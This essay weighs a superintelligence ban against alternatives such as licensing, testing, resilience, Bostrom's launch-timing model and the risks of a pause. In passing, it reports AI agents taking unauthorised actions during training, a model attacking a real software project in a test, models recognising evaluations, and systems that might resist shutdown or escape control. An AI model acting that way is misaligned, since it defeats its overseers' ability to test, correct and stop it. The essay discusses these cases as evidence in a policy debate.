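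This compares the benefits of present AI with the risks of future AI. A ban that covered only superintelligence would keep the present benefits and sacrifice future ones, which, like the risks, are predictions. His comparison works better against the American bill as written, because its list of forbidden abilities would outlaw some AI that people already use. His point about China is a good argument that an American ban alone would have a small r, but not that an international one would. The incidents OpenAI has disclosed since he wrote make it harder to call AI systems mere tools.

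Audits and incident monitoring are only two of the alternatives.

Licensing means a regulator decides who may build or release powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that criminals would ignore the rules while honest companies left the market. If many products then relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at the licensed companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

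This is a strong objection to licensing ordinary AI. It is weaker at the frontier, where *Against Doom & Pause AI*, by the blogger SE Gyges, estimates that perhaps five companies do all the work anyway. Licensing can also turn into a ban if companies must prove that superintelligence is safe and nobody knows how. Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball discussed the limits of regulating AI like medicines in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Tegmark argued for precaution, while Ball put more weight on experimentation and competition.

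**Mandatory testing** would let a government examine a model before its release. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary commitments to such evaluations a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. They are warier of requiring approval for each new model, which they fear could lead to ever wider government control. Tests are less informative when models recognise them, as newer Claude models increasingly do. Testing before release also comes too late for anything that happens inside the company, and some of the agents in OpenAI's incidents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation.

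**Transparency** rules would make companies report what they are building. Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, would start with these rules. In *Radical Optionality*, they propose that governments avoid overregulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Their proposals include reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, channels for sharing information with allies, security standards for models, and staff who can test models. Regulators could also update legal definitions faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which would help with the problem of defining superintelligence in both the American and British bills.

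Winter and Bullock expect these measures to cost taxpayers some money but to have a negligible effect on innovation. They assume that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks, so an advocate who thinks extinction is nearly certain would reject that assumption. But they warn that if governments wait until the dangers are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Bullock (2026) presents the plan as an alternative both to leaving companies alone and to making them prove safety first.

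A triggered pause would stop development only if a model showed a dangerous capability. Governments would agree in advance on the capability, the test for it and the conditions for resuming. This may be the most proportionate option, since nobody would give up anything until the danger appeared. It would also answer people who think the risk is remote, because there would be no pause if they were right.

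But somebody has to enforce the trigger. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic was not obliged to stop, and if it had, other companies would have been free to continue. A company that would lose income by stopping also has a reason to argue that its model has not quite crossed the threshold.

Gyges considers AI a roughly normal science with serious dangers, like biology, and thinks calls for a ban distract from safety evaluations, release criteria and research into how models work. Campaigning for a ban may make these measures harder to get, but a radical demand can also make a moderate one look reasonable, and Gyges offers no evidence on which effect is stronger.

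### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to a ban. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that, like electricity or the internet, it is powerful but slow to change society because companies must build products and reorganise their work around it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

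They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They divide the measures into four groups:

- strengthening society in general, including a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research on AI risks and more technical expertise in government
- preparing directly for harm, with early-warning systems, incident reports and better defences
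- spreading AI and authority over it widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one

Narayanan and Kapoor think almost everyone should support the first three groups of measures. The fourth includes wide access to AI, which helps defenders if AI stays normal but could backfire by making a superintelligent system harder to contain. They concede this and say limiting who can obtain powerful AI would be appealing and possibly necessary if AI did become superintelligent. Because a government cannot fully prepare for both futures, they would pursue the fourth group cautiously and be ready to change course.

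The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) challenged them that May in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted much of their economic argument but thought AI's dangers were abnormal, because it develops new abilities that even its developers did not expect. He suggested that this might justify extraordinary regulation.

Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, was published the same month by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

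A ban on superintelligence clearly has the first feature. It need not have the last, since both the Sanders–Casar bill and Sobel's would go through a legislature. Whether it burdens the wrong people depends on the danger. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack is mainly to blame for that attack, but if a company builds a system that escapes its control, the company is mainly to blame.

Most of the examples that opponents of a ban give concern misuse. Internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a time teenagers could knock major websites offline. Society responded with safer software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Tools that find security flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them well. Governments could guard against biological weapons by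 screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restricting powerful models gains a few months at most, because openly released models soon catch up. A worldwide ban would be different, because rivals catch up quickly partly by following a leader, and a ban that every country obeyed would stop the leaders too. But Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that enforcement would become more intrusive as training gets cheaper still applies.

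They admit that resilience is hard to achieve in practice because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. The American government has done little of this, even where both camps agree. They think governments must either invest heavily in resilience or end up taking extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. So the choice may be between two steps that governments have not yet taken, passing a ban and funding resilience.

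How long their view will hold depends on how fast AI improves. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. METR estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by about 1.7 times. Both could be true, because AI could greatly help human researchers without running a project alone. But METR's estimate suggests that AI is changing research quickly at the company that makes it, where few of the usual obstacles to adoption apply.

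*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's impacts arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. Electricity also spread gradually, but power stations don't try to get round their operators' rules. The reply still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because a country needs good defences even more when it faces an abnormal technology.

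### What if there is no warning?

Prohibitionists answer that milder measures depend on noticing a problem in time and surviving it. Each measure needs something different to go right.

| Measure | What has to go right for it to prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Licensing | The regulator can tell a safe system from a dangerous one before anyone builds it |
| Mandatory testing | The model behaves in tests as it will in use, and does no grave harm before its release |
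| Transparency | Somebody understands the reports and has the time and power to act |
| Triggered pause | The dangerous capability appears in a test before the system can escape control |
| Resilience | People survive the first failure and can repair their defences |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect warnings, because organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has proved reliable in less critical work. A robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them as quickly as possible would fail long before anybody trusted it with something important.

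The incidents of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test, before anyone had decided to trust it with that power. But officials contained it quickly and published what they had learned, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. Warning signs do occur, so a prohibitionist who says there will be none is wrong. It is less clear whether a much more capable system would still reveal its faults in small failures. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to detect lies, but these methods work only as long as they keep up with the system being inspected.

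A stronger objection to a ban is that society can recover from many of the harms AI might cause. Audits, liability and incident reports have made cars and medicines safer because society survived each failure and corrected its cause. Society would likely also recover from fraud, lost jobs and most cyberattacks, so banning advanced AI to prevent them would be an overreaction. The case for prohibition is much stronger for a superintelligent system that resisted shutdown, because society might not be able to recover.

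In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, the campaigners Leahy and Alfour propose prohibiting only superintelligence, where they believe the risk of extinction is concentrated. They reject deregulation, and they also reject a ban on building American data centres because it doesn't directly address the danger and would still allow someone to build dangerous AI. Prohibiting superintelligence alone is proportionate to their fear, but the British bill, which their group ControlAI drafted, would restrict much more.

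## What would people alive today lose by waiting?

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent those deaths, a one-year ban would result in about 60 million deaths and a thirty-year ban in nearly two billion. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people should wait for AI to become safer, given that many of them will die before superintelligence arrives.

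Some advocates of a ban compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play. Nick Bostrom, who has written about human extinction since the early 2000s, prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, which adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient would gain many more years of better health. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that, although the deaths would come more slowly, one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

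Bostrom's calculations take a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but not because it would prevent later generations from being born. The impersonal view, which Bostrom leaves for later work, also counts everyone who might live in the future. The choice between the two views matters more than anything else in the paper.

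### When does the gamble lengthen life?

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could develop medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

Suppose that launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone immediately. Life expectancy after the launch is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if

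x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Launching AGI would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 140 even if it had a 90% chance of killing everyone. But that figure averages a 90% chance of dying at once with a 10% chance of living about 1,400 more years.

The limit depends heavily on what success would bring. Bostrom gives the first and third rows of this table, and the other two come from the same formula.

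| What a successful launch brings | Average years left | Launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years for everyone | 1,400 | 97% |
| 1,400 years for one person in ten, 40 for the rest | 176 | 77% |
| 60 years for everyone | 60 | 33% |
| A 1% chance of 1,400 years for everyone, otherwise 40 | 54 | 25% |

The second row reflects a worry among readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong that the rich might keep life extension for themselves. Nine people in ten would then share the risk and gain nothing, although the average outcome would still look excellent.

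Bostrom told one reader that he had picked the figure 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. He considers it cautious, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. He adds that a misaligned system might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. But the model doesn't include outcomes worse than death, such as a future in which a few people use AI to dominate everyone else permanently.

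### How long is it worth waiting?

People can also launch superintelligence later, once researchers have made it safer. Let p be the risk of catastrophe at launch, k the proportion by which that risk falls each year, and m the proportion of people who die each year.

Waiting improves the chance of a successful launch by k × p a year. But a share m of the population dies in that year, and each of those people loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as k × p is greater than m × (1 − p). The best time to launch is when the two are equal, which happens when

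p = m / (m + k).

If people have 40 years left on average, m is 1/40, or 2.5%. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. At first, a year of waiting adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success and loses only 1.25. After about nine years, the risk is down to 20%, and another year of waiting would add 2 points and lose 2, so it is time to launch.

Bostrom's full formula replaces m in the numerator with m minus the death rate after a successful launch, because people also enjoy the years they spend waiting. It also treats safety progress as continuous. These refinements change the result only slightly. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6%.

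The table gives his results for other assumptions.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 95% | Wait 31.4 years | Wait 15.5 years | Wait 4.8 years |

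The paper prints 14.3 years in the bottom left cell, but a LessWrong reader who recoded the model found this was a mistake. The formula gives 31.4 years.

The wait should be short if safety improves either very slowly or very quickly. If it improves very slowly, people die during the wait for little reduction in risk, and if it improves very quickly, the safety work is soon finished. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects it to fall by a tenth each year should launch immediately, because 10% is already below the limit. Scher and colleagues call a 10% risk unacceptable and expect their halt to last for decades. On Bostrom's assumptions, waiting that long makes sense only for someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely and safety research is slow.

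However, the model exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year, which is less than a third of the model's 2.5%. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but only by assuming that young people die as fast as old ones. With a death rate of 0.8%, under the simple rule, people would launch once the risk fell to about 7%, which would take around 18 years if it started at 50%. If it started at 10%, they would wait about three years instead of launching now. The true answers lie between the two sets of figures, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

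How long people should want to wait also depends on their age. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch almost immediately, while someone with sixty years left should prefer to wait about twelve years. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He thinks a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch sooner.

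One could object that an early death is a greater misfortune for the young, because a person who has reached seventy has already had a full life. Bostrom accepts that this would favour a much longer wait, but he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

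Better medicine could greatly reduce what people lose by waiting. Bostrom says that if people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, a fifty-year wait would mean fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does now. LessWrong readers complained that he never estimates how likely this is. He answered that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. So the more medical AI a government's ban allows, the less people would lose by waiting for superintelligence.

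### Impatience and caution

The calculation so far gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, which makes each year count for about 3% less than the one before. After discounting, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so success makes life less than twice as valuable instead of 35 times. The highest risk worth taking in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%.

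If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, that limit rises again, to about 72%. But even making life a thousand times better would not justify launching immediately however high the risk. A better future makes it more important to survive to see it, and waiting may improve the odds of that.

Bostrom then adjusts for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin if heads doubled their remaining years and tails killed them. He assumes that each extra year adds a little less value than the last, so a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as good. The rate of decline comes from health economics studies in which people compare lifespans of ordinary length. Nobody knows whether it holds for a life of many centuries.

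The effects of these changes depend heavily on how quickly AI becomes safer. In the table, the assumed starting risk is 50%, and each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| Version of the model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | Wait 29 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| With life twice as good after a successful launch | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years |
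| With caution about large gambles | Wait 4.4 years | Wait 8.4 years |

If safety research makes steady progress, the model's optimal wait stays within a few years of nine years. If progress is slow, it ranges from no wait at all to nearly three decades. Bostrom says that his main pattern of short waits is robust, which is fair for steady progress (the right-hand column) but not for slow progress (the left). He also advises readers not to dwell on exact figures. Nobody has measured how fast the risk falls, so we don't know which column describes the real world.

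### What if superintelligence only made people richer?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) studies a similar choice in which the main benefit is economic growth. He asks when people should continue rapid progress in AI and when they should stop. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, he began with rough calculations and was surprised by the results.

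Markus' Academy (2023), a summary of a lecture by Jones, describes two models. In the simpler one, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction in any given year. Suppose the AI raises everyone's spending by 10% each year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times what a person spends in a year. The 1% risk is then equivalent to losing 6% of spending, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner keeps the AI running for another year.

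As people get richer, they have more to lose. In the standard version of the model, each 10% rise in income adds the same amount of satisfaction. After 40 years, a year of life is worth ten times a year's spending, so the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction equals the gain from the extra growth, and the planner stops the AI. By then people are about 55 times as rich, but they have run a one-in-three risk of extinction.

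Small changes to the assumptions overturn this result. If the annual risk is 2%, the planner never starts, because the 12% loss from the first year's risk exceeds the 10% gain. If extra money loses its value faster as people get richer, the planner may stop in less than five years, after accepting a total risk of about 4%. On that assumption, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most about 14%, because more money has limited benefit for a person who already lives well.

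Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones's work that much more total risk is worth accepting if AI also lowers death rates. An extra year of healthy life can be worth as much as the year before it, whereas an extra million dollars means little to a billionaire. The argument against waiting therefore rests mainly on life extension. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring great wealth but only ordinary medical progress should accept much less risk than Bostrom's headline figure.

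Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds pauses during which AI becomes safer. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and the corrected results favor a pause in some cases.

### Why pause late rather than early?

Bostrom's more elaborate model divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest just after researchers build AGI, because they can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

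In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% over the following year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. A risk that starts at 50% drops to 35% after the first period and to 26% a year later. If researchers had instead paused for the same sixteen months before AGI existed, with the risk falling by 5% a year, it would have dropped only to about 47%.

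In this scenario, the best late pause lasts less than four months if the risk starts at 5%, about sixteen months if it starts at 20% or 50%, and a little over six years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that developers should reach AGI quickly and then release it carefully.

In the model, speeding up development is often better as well. Suppose that AGI is ten years away, that launching it today would carry a 50% risk, and that the risk falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. If developers could build AGI now, the best course in the model would be to do so and then pause for sixteen months, which leaves a 26% risk. Waiting ten years before the same pause would reduce the risk to 16%, but building AGI now is still better in the model, partly because 22% of people would die in those ten years.

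This recommendation depends on the inflated death rate. At the actual rate of about 0.8% a year, about 8% of people would die in ten years. The average person's chance of living to see a successful launch would be about 78% with the slower plan and 74% with the faster one, so the only remaining reason to choose the faster plan would be impatience for the benefits.

A larger problem is that the model assumes AGI is dangerous only once it is launched. People who want to stop before AGI exists fear that it could escape or be stolen while still in the laboratory, or that it could quickly build something more powerful. Several of the incidents that OpenAI reported in 2026 happened during training or evaluation, when a late pause would have been under way. If an unreleased AGI is itself dangerous, the early months of study are less worthwhile than the model implies. Competition could also cut the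 pause short, and Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead.

He also models safety tests. Researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails the test equals the remaining risk. The best policy in this model is to launch after good results and keep working after bad ones, instead of setting a date in advance. In one scenario, testing extends the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk, because good results allow earlier launches.

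Testing improves the outcome in every scenario, though never by more than 4%. This favours a prohibition that ends when clear conditions are met, rather than one with a fixed length. But the model assumes that a dangerous system cannot recognise a test and behave well until the test ends.

### Who agreed to the operation?

One of Bostrom's footnotes says that the risk can also represent the share of the population expected to die. A LessWrong reader pointed out that the simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would accept that plan, and anyone who cares about the future should consider the gamble even worse, because the plan would leave survivors who could have children and rebuild.

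Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also argued that killing people to benefit others may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same. The plan would also be less equal than the gamble, because some people would die while others lived for centuries, whereas the gamble gives everyone the same fate.

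These are good reasons to think the gamble is fairer than the massacre. But even on the first reply, a longer average life cannot justify a launch by itself, and the reader pointed out that the more complex models also allow considerable risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, even the cautious version puts the launch at a point when there is still a 21% chance of killing everyone.

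An operation with poor odds is permissible mainly because the patient agreed to it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that the paper never mentions consent. He says in *Full speed ahead!* that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition, which even he considers a bit much, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. The 2025 poll described earlier suggests that developers lack such a majority in the United States, and nobody has polled the rest of the world.

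Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He thinks an average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000, and would question the sanity of anyone who asked. He offers no survey, and a person dying of cancer might answer differently. But people do want things that life expectancy leaves out, such as grandchildren and the survival of their culture. Bostrom concludes that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since the young want their parents to live and the old want their grandchildren to, but his argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

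Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom recommend haste and then disown the recommendation. This is partly unfair. Bostrom states the restriction in his title and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, not least because a pause can go wrong in many ways. When asked on LessWrong, he said he would endorse the person-affecting view only as one part of a sensible moral outlook.

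Still, the paper's conclusion says without qualification that surgery is the right comparison, and people repeat such lines more often than caveats. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduces the abstract, which mentions the person-affecting view but not the warning about policy.

### What about people who are not yet born?

A patient who dies in surgery usually leaves a family behind, but if superintelligence kills everyone, no families will remain. The person-affecting view gives this loss no separate weight.

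Bostrom made the opposite case in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which concluded that safety matters far more than speed. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives that their stars could support, even if all of them were ordinary biological humans. But galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for one billion, a delay of ten million years would waste only 1% of the total. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

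We can compare the two views using the simple rule from earlier if m now stands for whatever a year's delay destroys. The table again assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

| What a year's delay destroys | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of the people now alive | 20% | 9 years |
| 0.1% of humanity's future, through dangers such as nuclear war | 1% | 37 years |
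| One billionth of humanity's future, through unused stars | About 1 in 100 million | 170 years |

The 0.1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how likely other existential catastrophes are. The last row also assumes that safety keeps improving at the same pace for 170 years, which Bostrom doubts. Even so, the table shows that two people who agree on every fact about AI could disagree by more than a century about when to launch it.

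Bostrom has changed which view he works out in detail, but he has not contradicted himself. The 2003 paper already said that someone who counts only existing people should care about speed as well as safety, because those people must survive long enough to benefit.

People's behavior gives some support to the person-affecting view. Governments spend far more on the living than on distant generations, and most people worry more about a parent with Alzheimer's than about people in the thirtieth century. One of Bostrom's defenders on LessWrong cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

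But taken strictly, the view has consequences that few people would accept. If everyone became infertile tomorrow but lived happily to old age, the only thing wrong with the end of humanity, on this view, would be any distress to the living. A critic on LessWrong also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. They would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and we would probably not be here.

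Most people seem to mix the two views, caring most about those alive now and somewhat about those who come later. The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table tested what such a mixture would imply. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, then on the purely person-affecting view the best wait is eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations would wait eleven years. The longer wait would cut the risk from 19% to about 6%, and the person could still expect to live another thousand years.

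With the same sacrifice, every launch in Bostrom's first set of results comes at least four years later, and many come ten to twenty years later. If people would give up half their life expectancy, every delay is at least 28 years. So even a modest concern for future generations turns Bostrom's case for haste into a case for waiting a decade or more, provided that the time makes AI safer.

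## Could a pause raise the risk it is meant to lower?

Bostrom's calculations assume that somebody can stop AI development and restart it at the right time, but governments might stop it too early, stop only the most careful developers, or restart it badly. In the same paper, Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. He finds them plausible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. He also mentions possible good side effects. For example, even a failed campaign might bring in money for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative to pausing.

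Several of these worries came up in September 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a week-long debate on pausing AI. The participants agreed that AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would help. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would weaken safety research, make later progress more sudden and push development towards less careful people.

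Belrose was more optimistic about alignment than most advocates of a pause, and her conclusion partly depends on this. Someone who expects alignment to succeed anyway will see little benefit in extra time, so even small side effects can outweigh it.

### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

If a ban stops companies from training larger models but factories keep making chips, the result is a compute overhang, a buildup of computing power that companies can use all at once later.

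Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year, but governments ban larger runs for two years without limiting chip production. When the ban ends, a company can train a model with 4 × 4 = 16 times as much compute as the largest model before the ban. Without the ban, it would have reached that amount in two steps, and people would have had a year to find faults in the intermediate model.

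The ban therefore does harm by making developers skip the intermediate model, even though the model they build afterward is no more powerful than the one the world would have had by then without a ban. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability, because developers would have little time to notice a problem and their older AI systems would be too weak to help supervise the new one.

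The size of the jump depends on which kinds of progress continue during the ban. Belrose considered only better chips. Chip performance for a given price doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, so she expected a sixteenfold gain after ten years. Algorithms may also improve, and on the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, that would have the same effect as tripling the number of chips each year.

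| What continues during a two-year ban on larger training runs | Jump when the ban ends |
|---|---|
| Available compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms keep improving | 16 × 9 = 144 times |
| Available compute grows fourfold a year | 16 times |
| Algorithms keep improving | 9 times |
| Companies spend the same on chips each year, but the chips get better | At least 1.7 times |
| Chip stocks and algorithms both stay the same | None |

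The figure in the first row is probably too high, because researchers who could not train large models would find it harder to test new algorithms. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could use them only to run existing models.

Limiting the number of chips, not just tracking them, would remove the sixteenfold jump, since companies would have to wait for factories to make more chips after the ban ended. The research limits in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would reduce the overhang, but owners could switch their chips from running existing models to training new ones as soon as the treaty ended. A strict limit on chips would prevent this but leave less computing power for today's AI, including its medical uses.

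Governments could also lift a ban gradually. David Manheim, who argued for a pause in the debate, objected in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that nobody was proposing to remove every limit at once. In the example above, governments could let the largest permitted training run grow eightfold a year after the ban. Its size would then take four years to reach what it would have been without the ban, with no sixteenfold jump. Belrose doubts that governments would keep to such a schedule, especially if countries outside the pause were catching up. This is a good objection to a pause in a few countries, but it is weaker if the pause binds every serious competitor.

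*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that the overhang matters little compared with the acceleration that will come once AI does AI research by itself. If so, progress could become dangerously sudden even without a pause. But a ban that let existing models work on new algorithms could still end with a large jump.

An overhang reduces the benefit of a pause but does not necessarily cancel it. If two more years of safety research cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth, the pause would raise the overall risk only if the sudden restart increased the remaining risk by more than a quarter (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured either effect.

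### Would less careful developers take over?

A pause that binds only some developers gives the others time to catch up. Belrose expected the researchers who cared least about safety to move to laboratories in countries without a pause, or to work for them remotely. *We're Not Ready*, another forum post on pausing, warns that if the rules were full of loopholes and compliance depended largely on honour, the people most worried about AI would stop while the least worried raced ahead.

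Whether a pause would raise the risk for the United States depends largely on its lead over China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In November 2026, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, and said that the United States had about seven times as much computing capacity. Ahmed (2026) likewise says in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

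The Chinese state newspaper China Daily describes a much closer race. Its article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other estimates, because it may take several months to improve a model's performance by a few per cent. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile".

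American companies could stop for perhaps six to nine months before Chinese companies caught up. If they stopped for two years and Chinese companies kept up their present pace, China would end up more than a year ahead. Chinese progress might slow without American models to learn from, so that lead is probably an overestimate.

Losing the lead matters only if the new leader is more dangerous. Suppose a careful developer would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless one 30%, and a pause cuts both risks by a fifth, to 8% and 24%. If the careful developer would otherwise have stayed ahead, the pause raises the overall risk if it has more than a one-in-eight chance of putting the careless one in front. But for someone who puts the two risks at 95% and 97%, a pause that cuts both by a fifth lowers the overall risk whoever leads. This is one reason people who expect almost certain extinction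 worry less about China taking the lead.

### What happened when Singapore paused

Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of concerns about energy and land. Construction continued elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Nat Purser, a policy advocate, uses this example in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* to argue that an American moratorium would also push data centres abroad.

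Singapore's experience is good evidence that companies will build elsewhere, but some of that construction would probably have happened anyway. Singapore also had no control over the supply of chips. The United States has considerable control, though Purser thinks this control is slowly declining as countries such as China develop their own supply.

Purser was responding to a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, six months before the Sanders–Casar bill. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, called it "a reasonable pause". To prevent companies from moving the work abroad, the bill would ban exports of advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable laws on safety, workers and the environment. The ban would slow the move abroad, but would also make a country's access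 to chips depend partly on rules unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The bill also shows how a pause can be poorly targeted. According to Purser, its definition of an AI data centre covers some sites that companies use for ordinary online services. The moratorium would continue until Congress passed laws on several other subjects, including electricity prices and union labour, so an advance in AI safety would not be enough to end it. Bostrom warns of rules like these that raise costs and create paperwork without reducing the main danger.

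### Does anyone want a unilateral pause?

The blogger Scott Alexander complains in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that opponents keep attacking a unilateral pause, which almost nobody has proposed. In his imagined debate, the supporter asks America to negotiate a pause with China, and the opponent repeatedly replies that America must not pause alone. Alexander quotes the campaign group PauseAI, Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, who all want other countries to stop too. Manheim also wanted "a multilateral agreement centered on countries and international corporations", as Rob Bensinger of MIRI noted in *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”*.

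Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy, accepts that advocates want a treaty but doubts they would get one. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), he argues that a pause could pass Congress only with votes from people who care more about jobs, electricity bills or the power of technology companies. Those legislators would want a success before the next election, and a treaty would take much longer. They would probably pass the American part first and promise to deal with the rest later, which Leicht considers worse than no pause.

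*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that the national security establishment would strongly oppose an American pause, so the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht answers that this requires a very particular balance of power, with the establishment too weak to stop the pause altogether but strong enough to delay it for months or years during negotiations.

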